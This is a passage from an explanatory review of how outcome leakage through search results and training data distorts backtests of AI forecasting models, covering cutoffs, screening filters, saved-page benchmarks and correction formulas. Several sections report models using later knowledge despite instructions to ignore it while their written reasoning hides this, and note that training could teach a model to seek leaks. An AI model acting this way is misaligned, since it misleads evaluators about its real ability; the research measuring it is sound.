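Deleting every page with later information, usually by having another model screen the results, also removes any evidence on those pages that was fair to use. Paleka and colleagues warn that this loss can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose a newspaper's guide to the Wisconsin primary called Hong the clear favourite in July 2026, and the editors added Crowley's victory in August. A forecaster on the eve of the vote would have read the July version and become more confident in Hong. If the model in the backtest gives Hong 70% instead of 95% because the guide was deleted, its score improves from 0.9025 to 0.49, even though it is no better at forecasting.

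When the favourite wins, the same deletion worsens the score from 0.0025 to 0.09. If 95% favourites win 95% of the time and deletion affects all questions equally, the average score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.11, so the test understates the forecaster's ability. Deletion makes a forecaster look better overall only if it is much more common on questions with surprising outcomes. It could be, since editors have more reason to rewrite a page after an upset, but nobody has measured this.

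A screening model that knows the outcome can introduce bias. Chai and colleagues give theirs the correct answer and tell it to block pages that state or strongly imply that answer. One question was whether *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, which it did. The screening model blocked *Variety*'s final predictions, published two days before the announcement, because *Bugonia* was on the list. The article would presumably have got through if the magazine had left the film out. Rules like this remove correct predictions but leave wrong ones. In a sample of page visits that Chai and colleagues checked, 14 of the 55 blocked pages were safe. They accept wrongly blocking some safe pages because an agent can usually find the same information elsewhere, whereas one missed leak can give it the answer.

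Other screening rules remove fair evidence regardless of the outcome. The filter in *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting forecasters, also drops scheduled events and speculation about the period after the cutoff. For example, it would drop a central bank's published meeting calendar, which any forecaster at the time could have consulted. The audit of the filter covers only the results it kept, so the amount of fair evidence it removed is unknown.

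Deleting pages that are kept up to date is especially harmful because they are often the best sources. In November 2021 the missile database already listed North Korea's launches since 1984, which a forecaster could use to estimate how often launches happen. A tester who deletes the page because of the launches in 2022 and 2023 also loses the earlier ones, and can recover them only from a copy saved at the time.

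## Does a training cutoff keep the outcomes out of a model?

A tester can stop search leakage by removing the search tool or limiting it to pages saved at the time, but neither step affects what the model learned in training. Testers usually guard against memory leakage by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which most developers publish as a month and a year. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish this date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and that it doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer.

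### How later facts get past the cutoff

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The published cutoff may refer only to pretraining. People write some of the post-training material months later, so it can include a little news from after the cutoff.

The system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, can contain facts from after the training cutoff. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A backtest run through the app would have given the model that fact regardless of its training data.

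Their best-known example concerns the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The two governments did not announce the meeting until 8 November. Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm that this was a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. The model's answer fits either explanation, since it first calls the meeting "planned" and then reports that it took place. The example does show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because a one-line change to the prompt reversed it.

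The model's release date is a safer bound, because nobody can train a model on text that doesn't exist yet. System prompts remain an exception. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) consider the release date less reliable for models that users can reach only through a company's servers, whereas anyone can check that a downloadable model's file hasn't changed. Using the release date also leaves fewer questions to test. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of July 2024, so a tester who waits for the release date gives up 13 months of events. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise, though for many newer models that would reach the release date anyway.

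### One model, several cutoffs

A single cutoff date also hides large differences between sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. The version that a model predicts best shows which month's Wikipedia it learned most thoroughly. For the RedPajama models, that was a version from 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Later web collections still contain many old copies of the same articles, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. Leaving out a source doesn't reliably remove its contents either. Another training set excluded Wikipedia's own site, but models trained on that set still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites.

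To find cutoffs in models' knowledge of the news, Pęzik and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They then used a statistical procedure to find the dates when each model's answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Sudden drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
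| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the worrying case for testers because it seems to have some knowledge of events up to seven months after its stated cutoff. More often, a model's knowledge declines before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in early 2023, almost two years before its stated cutoff, and to 0.05 at the end of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these drops reflect separate stages of training.

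An early drop doesn't make later questions safe. It marks the point where a model's knowledge becomes patchy, but one late document about the event in question can spoil a backtest. gpt-oss-120b's answers still scored 0.19 on average after September 2023, which could reflect lucky guesses, grading errors or a small amount of later training text. GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, but a model trained to decline such questions looks the same in this test as one that never saw the news.

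### Telling a model to forget

Questions from after every model's cutoff are scarce, so some researchers have used older ones and told the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. By their account, 201 resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, April 2024, and 276 resolved after the latest, January 2025. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the two groups of questions are equally difficult, models that obey the instruction should do about equally well on both.

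Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, including 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues think heavy news coverage makes events such as elections harder for a model to suppress.

They also asked the models to write out their reasoning, hoping this would help the models respect the date. Adding this request to the existing instruction changed the scores little. An automated check found no reference to later information in more than 98% of the written reasoning, and people who checked 36 of these texts agreed with it 94% of the time. A tester who relied on the reasoning to mention later events would therefore have missed most of the leak.

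Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of a new member. More often the reasoning was ordinary. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, proposed a starting point of 10–20%, and then answered 4%. Knowledge of the outcome, which was "no", may have lowered the estimate, but a cautious forecaster could have given the same answer without it, so the text doesn't show whether the model used that knowledge.

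Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Their reasoning contained slightly fewer references to later events, yet their remaining gap was larger, at 0.086 in Brier score compared with 0.064 for the other six. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, which may teach a model to justify an answer it already has, but they didn't test that explanation. The three reasoning models might instead have memorized more news than the other six, which include two small enough to run on a single machine.

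Other papers also find that such instructions work only partly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports both successes and failures, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) offers an improved prompt that reduces leakage but, by its own account, can't guarantee forgetting.

### Are the later questions simply harder?

A gap between earlier and later questions could also arise if the later ones are harder. Li and colleagues checked this with the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The crowd scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011, while the models' scores differed by about 0.13. So the questions were about equally hard for people who saw them when they opened. But the instruction placed the models in January 2023 for every question. An event in 2025 is much further from that date than one in 2023,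 so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might forecast it less well.

The most direct test by Li and colleagues uses questions from the last three months of 2024. This period falls after the stated September 2024 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but before the cutoff they give for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. General ability doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. Each model's score also worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

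This is good evidence that DeepSeek's later training data helped it, but it doesn't show how. The model might have memorized outcomes, or its data might have covered October and November 2024 more fully, which would help it forecast December without having seen the results. With only two models, some of the gap could also come from differences in which subjects each is good at. The main text gives neither the number of questions in this comparison nor a margin of error.

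DeepSeek's cutoff is uncertain too. Li and colleagues list it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Pęzik and colleagues found no official cutoff for two earlier versions, V3 and V3.1, but found that both models' knowledge of the news dropped in July 2024. If V3.2 is similar, its training data contained only scattered reports about the period it supposedly remembered.

One published example raises a similar doubt about the main experiment. The questions supposedly beyond every cutoff include whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and its reasoning cites a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. If several such questions got into the later group, the true gap is probably larger than the one reported, because leaked information would have helped the models on both groups of questions.

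### What memory does to a ranking

Memory leakage matters most when a test compares models with different cutoffs. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without search tools about 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money market. Ten were commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and five were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The initial set had 208 questions, and adding 46 more brought the number that resolved after every model's stated cutoff to 94.

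| Average forecast of | Initial 208 questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Excess error of the small models | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The small models have older cutoffs, so they had seen few of the outcomes in either set, and their score hardly changed. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the commercial models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, correctly answered 70% of the questions that had resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved afterwards. The order of the 15 models also changed, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from fourteenth to sixth.

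Douven used only the 48 clean questions from the initial set to check whether the additional questions were responsible. The small models' excess error was then 13.4%, still far below 35.8%. Moving every cutoff by a month in either direction made little difference.

It is less certain that the commercial models' advantage mostly reflects knowledge of outcomes. Both groups did worse on the clean questions than a constant 50% forecast, so a small gap there may only mean that neither group could forecast these events without news. Douven also acknowledges that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking, and some of the changes in order must be noise. On the initial set, the commercial models together scored only 0.254, even though their training data could have included many of the outcomes. A model trained on text published after an event may not retain what happened, especially for the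 minor events common on Manifold.

Douven also used the 160 older questions to train two programs to combine the 15 forecasts. Leakage affects this step too, because a program can learn to rely on models that have memorized outcomes, which doesn't help with new events. The better program still scored 0.241 on the clean questions, against 0.313 for a simple average. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so much of the improvement could come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%.

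### Better on older questions without any leak

A model can also score higher on older questions because of recency, its legitimate knowledge of the months before its cutoff. To isolate this effect, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an older and a newer half and measured how far the model beat or trailed the crowd forecast on each. Four of the five did significantly better against the crowd on the older half, by up to 0.061.

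That figure is close to the 0.064 gap that Li and colleagues found in ordinary models, although the questions and the scoring differ. Their main conclusion still holds, because a model told to stop at January 2023 shouldn't be using background knowledge from 2024 either. But we can't tell from the size of their gap how often the models remembered outcomes. A sharp break exactly at a model's cutoff is better evidence that it remembered them, since the effect of recency should fade gradually. However, Li and colleagues plotted scores by quarter, and a steep slope can look like a break when each point covers three months.

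### Asking with nothing but a date

Memory can also be tested directly, by asking about an outcome without supplying anything to forecast from. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They read off the probability it assigns to each word and add two of them:

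lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it abstains. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The day before, Kodak had announced a large government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares then rose as much as 318%. A researcher who shows the model the loan headline and asks for a forecast can't tell whether a correct answer comes from judgment or memory.

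Lookahead propensity is well above zero for the years covered by the model's training and falls almost to zero in the year after its December 2023 cutoff. Gao and colleagues then tested whether memory affects forecasts from headlines. In the years before the cutoff, each step up in the model's reading of a headline was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This association was about a third stronger when lookahead propensity was one standard deviation higher. Forecasts of companies' investment from earnings calls showed a similar but weaker pattern.

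The days that a model remembers are often days of dramatic news, when a headline may be more informative, so some of this pattern could be legitimate. Gao and colleagues reply that the pattern disappears after the cutoff, but the propensity is then close to zero for nearly every company, which leaves little variation to test. The drop in propensity also does not prove that the model saw no later text. Pęzik and colleagues found that the same Llama model refused 96% of questions about events after September 2023, and training a model to say "unknown" about recent dates would produce such a drop even if some later text had got into the training data.

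### Models that stop at a set date

The cleanest comparison is with a model whose training data can't include the outcome. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained each model only on text available by its cutoff date. Their ChronoGPT family has a model for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions that can follow instructions, and *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a similar family with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A researcher can ask a model with a 2015 cutoff about events in 2016 and know that the outcomes were not in its training data.

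These models have between one and two billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. The largest such series that *DatedGPT* mentions has four billion. Models this small are too weak to show how well a leading model would forecast without memory of the outcomes. Comparing them with ordinary models of the same size is fairer, but it probably understates the leak in leading models, because larger models memorize more.

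Results so far differ by task. In a test of trading on news, He and colleagues found that a strategy did about as well with one of their dated models as with much larger ordinary ones. They concluded that memory gave only a modest advantage in this task, but warned that the size of the advantage depends on the model and on how researchers use it.

In *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar used these families to check the usual measures of memory. They studied the US Federal Reserve, whose statements and minutes economists now give to language models to help forecast the economy. They asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2% in each of 100 quarters, telling them only which quarter it was. They scored the answers by the chance that a model gives a strong quarter a higher probability than a weak one, so random guessing gets 0.5.

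Models that had no access to most of the outcomes scored as high as 0.64. A model can score above 0.5 by guessing from general associations with certain years or seasons, so such a score isn't proof of memory. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Arunkumar and colleagues compared them with ChronoGPT models whose training always ended before the quarter in question, and six of the seven scored reliably higher. The modern models had evidently retained information about which years were strong. The data couldn't show whether they had retained the results of individual quarters, because few years contained both strong and weak ones.

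A second set of questions asked only whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. A dated model that couldn't know the answers scored 0.79, so the modern models' scores of 0.64 to 0.95 don't by themselves show that they remembered the outcomes.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested membership scores, which are supposed to show whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One common version averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of words and word fragments that the model rated least likely, because a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely words. For the open model OLMo-2, they checked the result by searching its training data for distinctive phrases from each document. The score distinguished short statements from long minutes, and one era's language from another's, but among documents of the same kind and year it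 couldn't reliably distinguish those in the training data from the rest. The search also found no Federal Reserve text from after 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

A final test measured whether memory improved actual forecasts. It used each model's reading of the documents to help estimate economic growth in the current quarter, for 150 months between 2012 and 2024. Models that could have seen the outcomes had errors between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller than the dated models' errors. The test could reliably detect only a difference of about 9% or more, so it can't show whether memory helped. The basic forecasting method was also no better than predicting the average of past growth, so it was poorly suited to revealing an advantage from memory.

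### Correcting a score

Zhang and Stadie go further and try to subtract the effect of leakage from a backtest score. When a partial leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it improves a clean Brier score of b by

b · w(2 − w).

The inflation, B, is the average improvement over all exposed questions. Leakage makes the Brier score too low, so the corrected score is the measured score plus B.

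Nobody observes b or w, so the tester has to estimate B by other means. One way is to compare the audited model with a control model that hasn't seen the outcomes. Suppose the audited model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same questions. The audited model worsens by 0.08 and the control by 0.04. If recency affects both equally, the other 0.04 is leakage, and the audited model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.16. The control needn't be as good as the audited model, but its performance must change with time in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, as the control for a model from 2026, they got an apparent inflation of 0.055 that a better-matched control did not support.

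A second method looks for a sudden jump in a model's error at the training cutoff, assuming that error would change smoothly across that date without leakage. It doesn't need a control free of leakage, but it measures leakage only near the cutoff. Applying the result to all earlier questions requires a further assumption, which did not hold in a check on programming tests.

To test the methods, Zhang and Stadie created a leak of known size. They trained two copies of the same model on the same news-style documents about past forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from zero to 64. With no documents, the two copies scored the same. One document improved the score of the copy that saw the outcomes by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The leak helped most on questions that the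 other copy got badly wrong, as the formula predicts, but the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest fifth of questions.

The jump method dated the leak correctly but overestimated its size, giving 0.052 when the true average inflation was 0.024. Most of the stated outcomes were "no", so the copy exposed to them became more likely to answer "no" in general. This made it worse on later questions and widened the jump. A tester who added 0.052 to the score would have made about twice the correction needed. Zhang and Stadie therefore advise against using a jump at the cutoff to correct the whole test.

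Among leading models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a clear signal. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that two related OpenAI models had made before the events happened. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which could have been chance. The same method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff, so the 0.078 estimate is suggestive but could be too high.

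Five other models had seemed to do better on questions from before the test date, but none showed significant leakage when compared with a matched control. This doesn't rule out leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only inflation of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 and, by design, would miss a leak that was equally large on both sides of the date.

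## Can a test on past events be sealed?

Asking only about events after a model's knowledge cutoff removes most leakage from memory, but a forecaster also needs sources to read. The safest source is a collection of web pages saved before the event. A tester without one can filter live search results, or let the forecaster search freely and check for leaks afterwards.

### Pages saved before the event

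Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, saved tens of thousands of web pages for each of several hundred questions. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. During a test, the forecaster searches with a tool called RetroSearch, which returns only saved pages. A database of missile launches, for example, appears as it stood on the day it was saved, and no page can report an outcome that was still in the future that day. The results suggested that forecasts made this way were comparable to forecasts made on open questions with the live internet.

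*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition with 1,417 questions and about 10,100 saved pages for each. The questions date from October 2025 and resolved in December, so nobody could have written them from reports of the outcomes. Because the pages don't change, a tester can repeat a run exactly or try a new model under the same conditions. Two runs of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.130 on the same 1,367 questions.

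A saved collection could make the test too hard if it lacked evidence a forecaster would have found at the time. Liptay and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this from four models, which forecast first from their own searches of the saved pages and then from summaries that an earlier project had gathered on the live web. For three of the models, the two scores were within 0.005. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better with the saved pages, scoring 0.131 against 0.153. So the saved pages don't seem much poorer than the live web, although reading a summary is a different task from doing the research. Opus also attempted 200 especially hard questions eight times each, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues can't tell whether the collection lacked the crucial page, the question was too difficult, or the outcome was a real surprise.

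The order of search results can still leak hindsight into a test. According to *OracleProto*, RetroSearch sends each query to a live search engine and returns only the results in the saved collection. Their order therefore still reflects later events. Nobody has measured how much this helps a forecaster in Bench to the Future.

Saved pages also do not prevent memory leakage. Liptay and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 training cutoff, and its forecasts appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. They left it out of their comparison. By then, less than a year after its release, the first edition was out of date because its questions predated most leading models' training cutoffs.

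FutureSearch therefore has to keep writing questions and crawling pages. The third edition of its test, which it used to evaluate agents between June and August 2026, has 2,386 questions, including 371 with numeric answers. FutureSearch attributes the growth in questions to software, which now writes and resolves them. But the pages still have to be crawled before the event, so a tester can't add a question later if nobody saved its pages in time.

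### Replaying the news in order

*Bench to the Future* gives the forecaster one simulated date per question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead replays events in order, starting after the model's knowledge cutoff and adding to the material available to the agent at each step. A tester can then see whether the agent revises its forecasts sensibly as news arrives. The agent has no internet connection and searches an offline collection of news, so a present-day search engine doesn't determine what it reads.

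Replaying saved articles limits a forecaster to a narrower set of sources, without the databases and official pages it could consult on the open web. *OracleProto* also points out that FutureSim controls access by an article's date and doesn't check the text. If an editor updated an article after publication but before the crawler saved it, the article could reveal news too early in the replay.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers replayable environments for training as well as testing forecasters. A leak could do more damage in training, because a model rewarded for accurate forecasts may learn to look for leaks.

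In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) combine an offline archive with a screened live search. Their software can find events and write questions for any past date, so they can replace the questions when new models make them outdated. The first release has 287 questions. This method removes the need to crawl in advance, but writing questions after the events brings back the risk of selection leakage. Searching improved the scores of all eight models they tested, which could be the result of either useful evidence or leaks.

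### Filtering a live search

*OracleProto* uses the live web throughout. It tests 15 models, some at several settings, on 300 questions that had resolved between March and September 2026. Each question has a fixed list of answers, and the model picks one or more without giving probabilities.

The software first compares dates. A model may answer a question only if

knowledge cutoff ≤ information cutoff < resolution date.

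This rule excludes any question if the model's training data could have included the outcome or other news from after the information cutoff. The rule depends on the recorded dates being correct, and one of them looks doubtful. The records give gpt-oss-120b a training cutoff of January 2024, several months before the one OpenAI states. The error would be harmless here because OpenAI released the model seven months before the first question resolved.

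The forecaster then has six steps to search and answer. It can make up to four searches, each returning at most five results. It writes only the query, and the software adds the date limit, which the forecaster can't change.

Before the forecaster sees any results, a second model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen Flash, reads each one with its title, web address, publication date and the information cutoff. It removes results that mention anything after the cutoff, and it has instructions to remove doubtful ones too. If it gives no clear verdict, the software removes the result. This model never sees the question or the answer, so it can't single out correct predictions for removal. The screening model used by Chai and colleagues did that with *Variety*'s Oscar forecast.

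To measure how much the filter missed, the researchers took a random sample of 10,000 results it had kept. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol identified 137 of them, or 1.37%, as stating a fact from after the cutoff. People checked all 137 and agreed. They also checked 1,000 of the other 9,863 and found no leaks. If more than about 0.3% of the others had leaked, the checkers would probably have found at least one. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 1.7%, provided the checkers recognised the leaks they saw. The audit counts only stated facts, so it would miss a timeline that gives away an answer by leaving an event out.

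The researchers also measured how the filter affects scores. Four models answered all 300 questions without search, with search using both the date limit and the filter, and with search using only the date limit. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and random guessing would get about 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
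| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Without the filter, the models scored 13 to 16 points higher. In the main test, where every model had the filter, the best and worst results were 11 points apart, so omitting the filter for one model could plausibly move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Leaks don't explain all of that difference. The filter removed nearly 60% of the results without replacing them, so the forecasters had much less to read. Some removals were mistakes. For a question about the 2026 Hugo Awards, the filter discarded a page from September 2025 because it classified that date as later than the April 2026 cutoff.

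An answer can leak even when the search and filter follow the rules. One question was to name the top three drivers in the Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded resolution date was 8 June 2026, so the forecaster could read anything dated up to 7 June, but newspapers reported the result on 7 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at its low reasoning setting found such a report and answered correctly in all three attempts. At its default setting, it didn't search and was wrong every time. Setting the cutoff just one day before resolution makes such leaks more likely.

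The 300 questions will also expire. Under *OracleProto*'s date rule, a model with an October 2026 cutoff couldn't be tested on any of them. The researchers could replace them with questions about more recent events without having crawled anything in advance.

### Looking for leaks afterwards

Alur and colleagues let their AIA Forecaster search with a date limit and blocked some pages that leaked often, such as share-price histories and the Wikipedia entries of chess players. After the forecaster had finished, a language model judge looked for signs of later knowledge in the search results and in the passages that the forecaster cited. The judge knew the correct answer and could search the web to check whether a statement came from after the cutoff.

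Alur and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 502 search traces, the records of what the search service returned.

| | Real leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge raised a flag | 16 | 65 |
| Judge raised no flag | 9 | 412 |

The judge raised many false alarms and still missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. The paper nevertheless describes it as a high-recall detector, meaning one that catches most leaks but also raises many false alarms. Of the traces it did not flag, 98% were clean, mainly because leaks are rare.

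They then estimated the leak rate in a larger set of 4,411 search results, of which the judge had flagged 236. About a fifth of its flags were correct in the hand-checked sample, which implies about 47 real leaks among the 236. If the judge caught 64% of all leaks, as it did in the sample, it missed another 26. The estimated total is 73 leaks, or about 1.65% of the results.

That estimate may be too low. The judge flagged 16% of the traces in the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the larger set. Because flagged traces were overrepresented in the sample, the judge's catch rate looks better there than it would be overall. The sample's 421 unflagged traces included 9 leaks. If those traces were typical, the judge missed about 89 leaks in the larger set, and the total rate would be about 3.1%. That figure is also rough, since it depends on nine cases.

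Alur and colleagues also checked in two ways how much leaks affected the forecaster's score. Before the final corrections to its forecasts, it scored 0.1159 on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Removing every flagged response changed the score to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. Alur and colleagues conclude that leaks did not materially affect performance.

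The checks are good evidence that the leaks the judge caught made little difference to the score, but neither check covers the leaks the judge missed. The second check, which they call the worst case, also leaves out questions with fewer than five flags, although one leak can be enough to reveal an answer. A caption in their report describes this check as covering all flagged questions, which would be a much stronger test. The small change in the score fits the five-flag minimum better. If the affected questions previously scored about average, the check altered only about one question in 200.

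A judge that looks for later news can't find selection leakage either. One of Alur and colleagues' question sets, MarketLiquid, consists of markets that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. They chose forecast dates between each market's opening and its actual resolution, a schedule that Halawi and colleagues had avoided because it depends on when the event happens. Alur and colleagues hid the actual resolution date from the forecaster by showing only the official closing date, but the choice of questions still depended on when the markets resolved. They also ran a week of live forecasts, where none of these leaks could occur, but only 64 of the markets had closed when they scored the results.

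### Several safeguards together

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combines most of these measures in a system called BLF (Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster). Murphy used questions from late October and early November 2025 and models with stated training cutoffs no later than August. The search engine applies a date limit, and a second model screens the text of the results. The software also blocks any web address in the question, because the page may now show the outcome. Other tools supply share prices only up to the date limit and Wikipedia pages as they stood before it. These tools can't always undo later revisions to statistics, so a forecaster may see a corrected figure that wasn't available at the time.

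Murphy had another model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, check 2,272 search results from the October questions, including those the filter had removed. By Grok's labels, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also removed 577 clean results, about 30% of all the clean ones. Of the nearly 1,400 results it kept, 21 (1.5%) were leaks.

No person checked these verdicts in full, and Murphy gives examples of both models making mistakes. The filter removed a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. Grok counted a page about the conflict in Ethiopia as a leak because it linked to a report dated three days after the cutoff, although the page itself contained no later news.

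### Why 1.4% can mean a quarter of questions

Rates of 1.4% or 1.5% sound negligible, but a forecaster reads many results for each question. If each result leaks with probability r, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one of n results leaks is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

For r = 1.4% and n = 20, this probability is about 25%. A forecaster in *OracleProto* can request at most 20 results per question, but the filter removes more than half of them, and the 1.37% rate applies to those that remain. In the four-model comparison, an average of about seven results remained per attempt, which gives a probability of about 9%.

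The formula treats leaks as independent, but they probably aren't. The same updated page can appear in several searches, and some subjects, such as share prices, have many pages with live data. Leaks then cluster on fewer questions, so the formula overestimates the proportion of questions with a leak.

Murphy's audit allows a rough check of the formula. The forecaster used web search on 76 of the October questions, with about 18 retained results for each. The formula predicts at least one leak on about 24% of those questions. Grok found leaks on 14 of them, or 18%. The rate would be lower than predicted if leaks bunched on the same questions, but with only 76 questions the difference could be chance. The 18% is still twelve times the rate per result. Testers who report only the rate per result leave out the share of questions with a leak, which matters more for the score.

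Many of these leaks may not have helped, and Murphy warns that the rates don't measure the effect on forecasts. But even a small share of useful leaks can matter. If 18% of questions contain a leak and slightly more than a third of those leaks reveal the answer, the average score in the earlier example (0.20 on clean questions and 0.02 on revealed ones) improves by about 0.012. That equals the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the next-best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Liptay and colleagues' test.

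The table compares what the main designs control and what they leave open.

| Design | Control of memory leakage | Control of search leakage | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future 2, Liptay and colleagues | Uses only models with cutoffs before October 2025 | Returns only pages saved in advance | Present-day ranking; questions expire as cutoffs advance |
| *FutureSim* | Starts the replay after the model's cutoff | Searches an offline news collection, by date | Articles with wrong dates; few sources besides news |
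| Wang and colleagues | Writes new questions as cutoffs advance | Combines an archive with screened live search | Questions written after the events |
| *OracleProto* | Compares dates for every model and question | Sets the date outside the model's control; filters text without seeing the question | Present-day ranking; results published before the official resolution date; lost evidence |
| AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues | Uses a main model with an earlier cutoff | Applies a date limit, blocks some pages and audits afterwards | Leaks the judge misses; present-day ranking; choice of questions |
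| BLF, Murphy | Uses only models with earlier stated cutoffs | Applies date limits to search and data tools, filters text and blocks pages named in the question | Leaks on about 18% of questions that used web search; present-day ranking; revised statistics |
| Agentic Time Machine, Chai and colleagues | Does not compare cutoffs, according to *OracleProto* | Filters text with knowledge of the answer | Memory leakage; selective removal of correct predictions |

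## How do the live benchmarks work, and what do they guard against?

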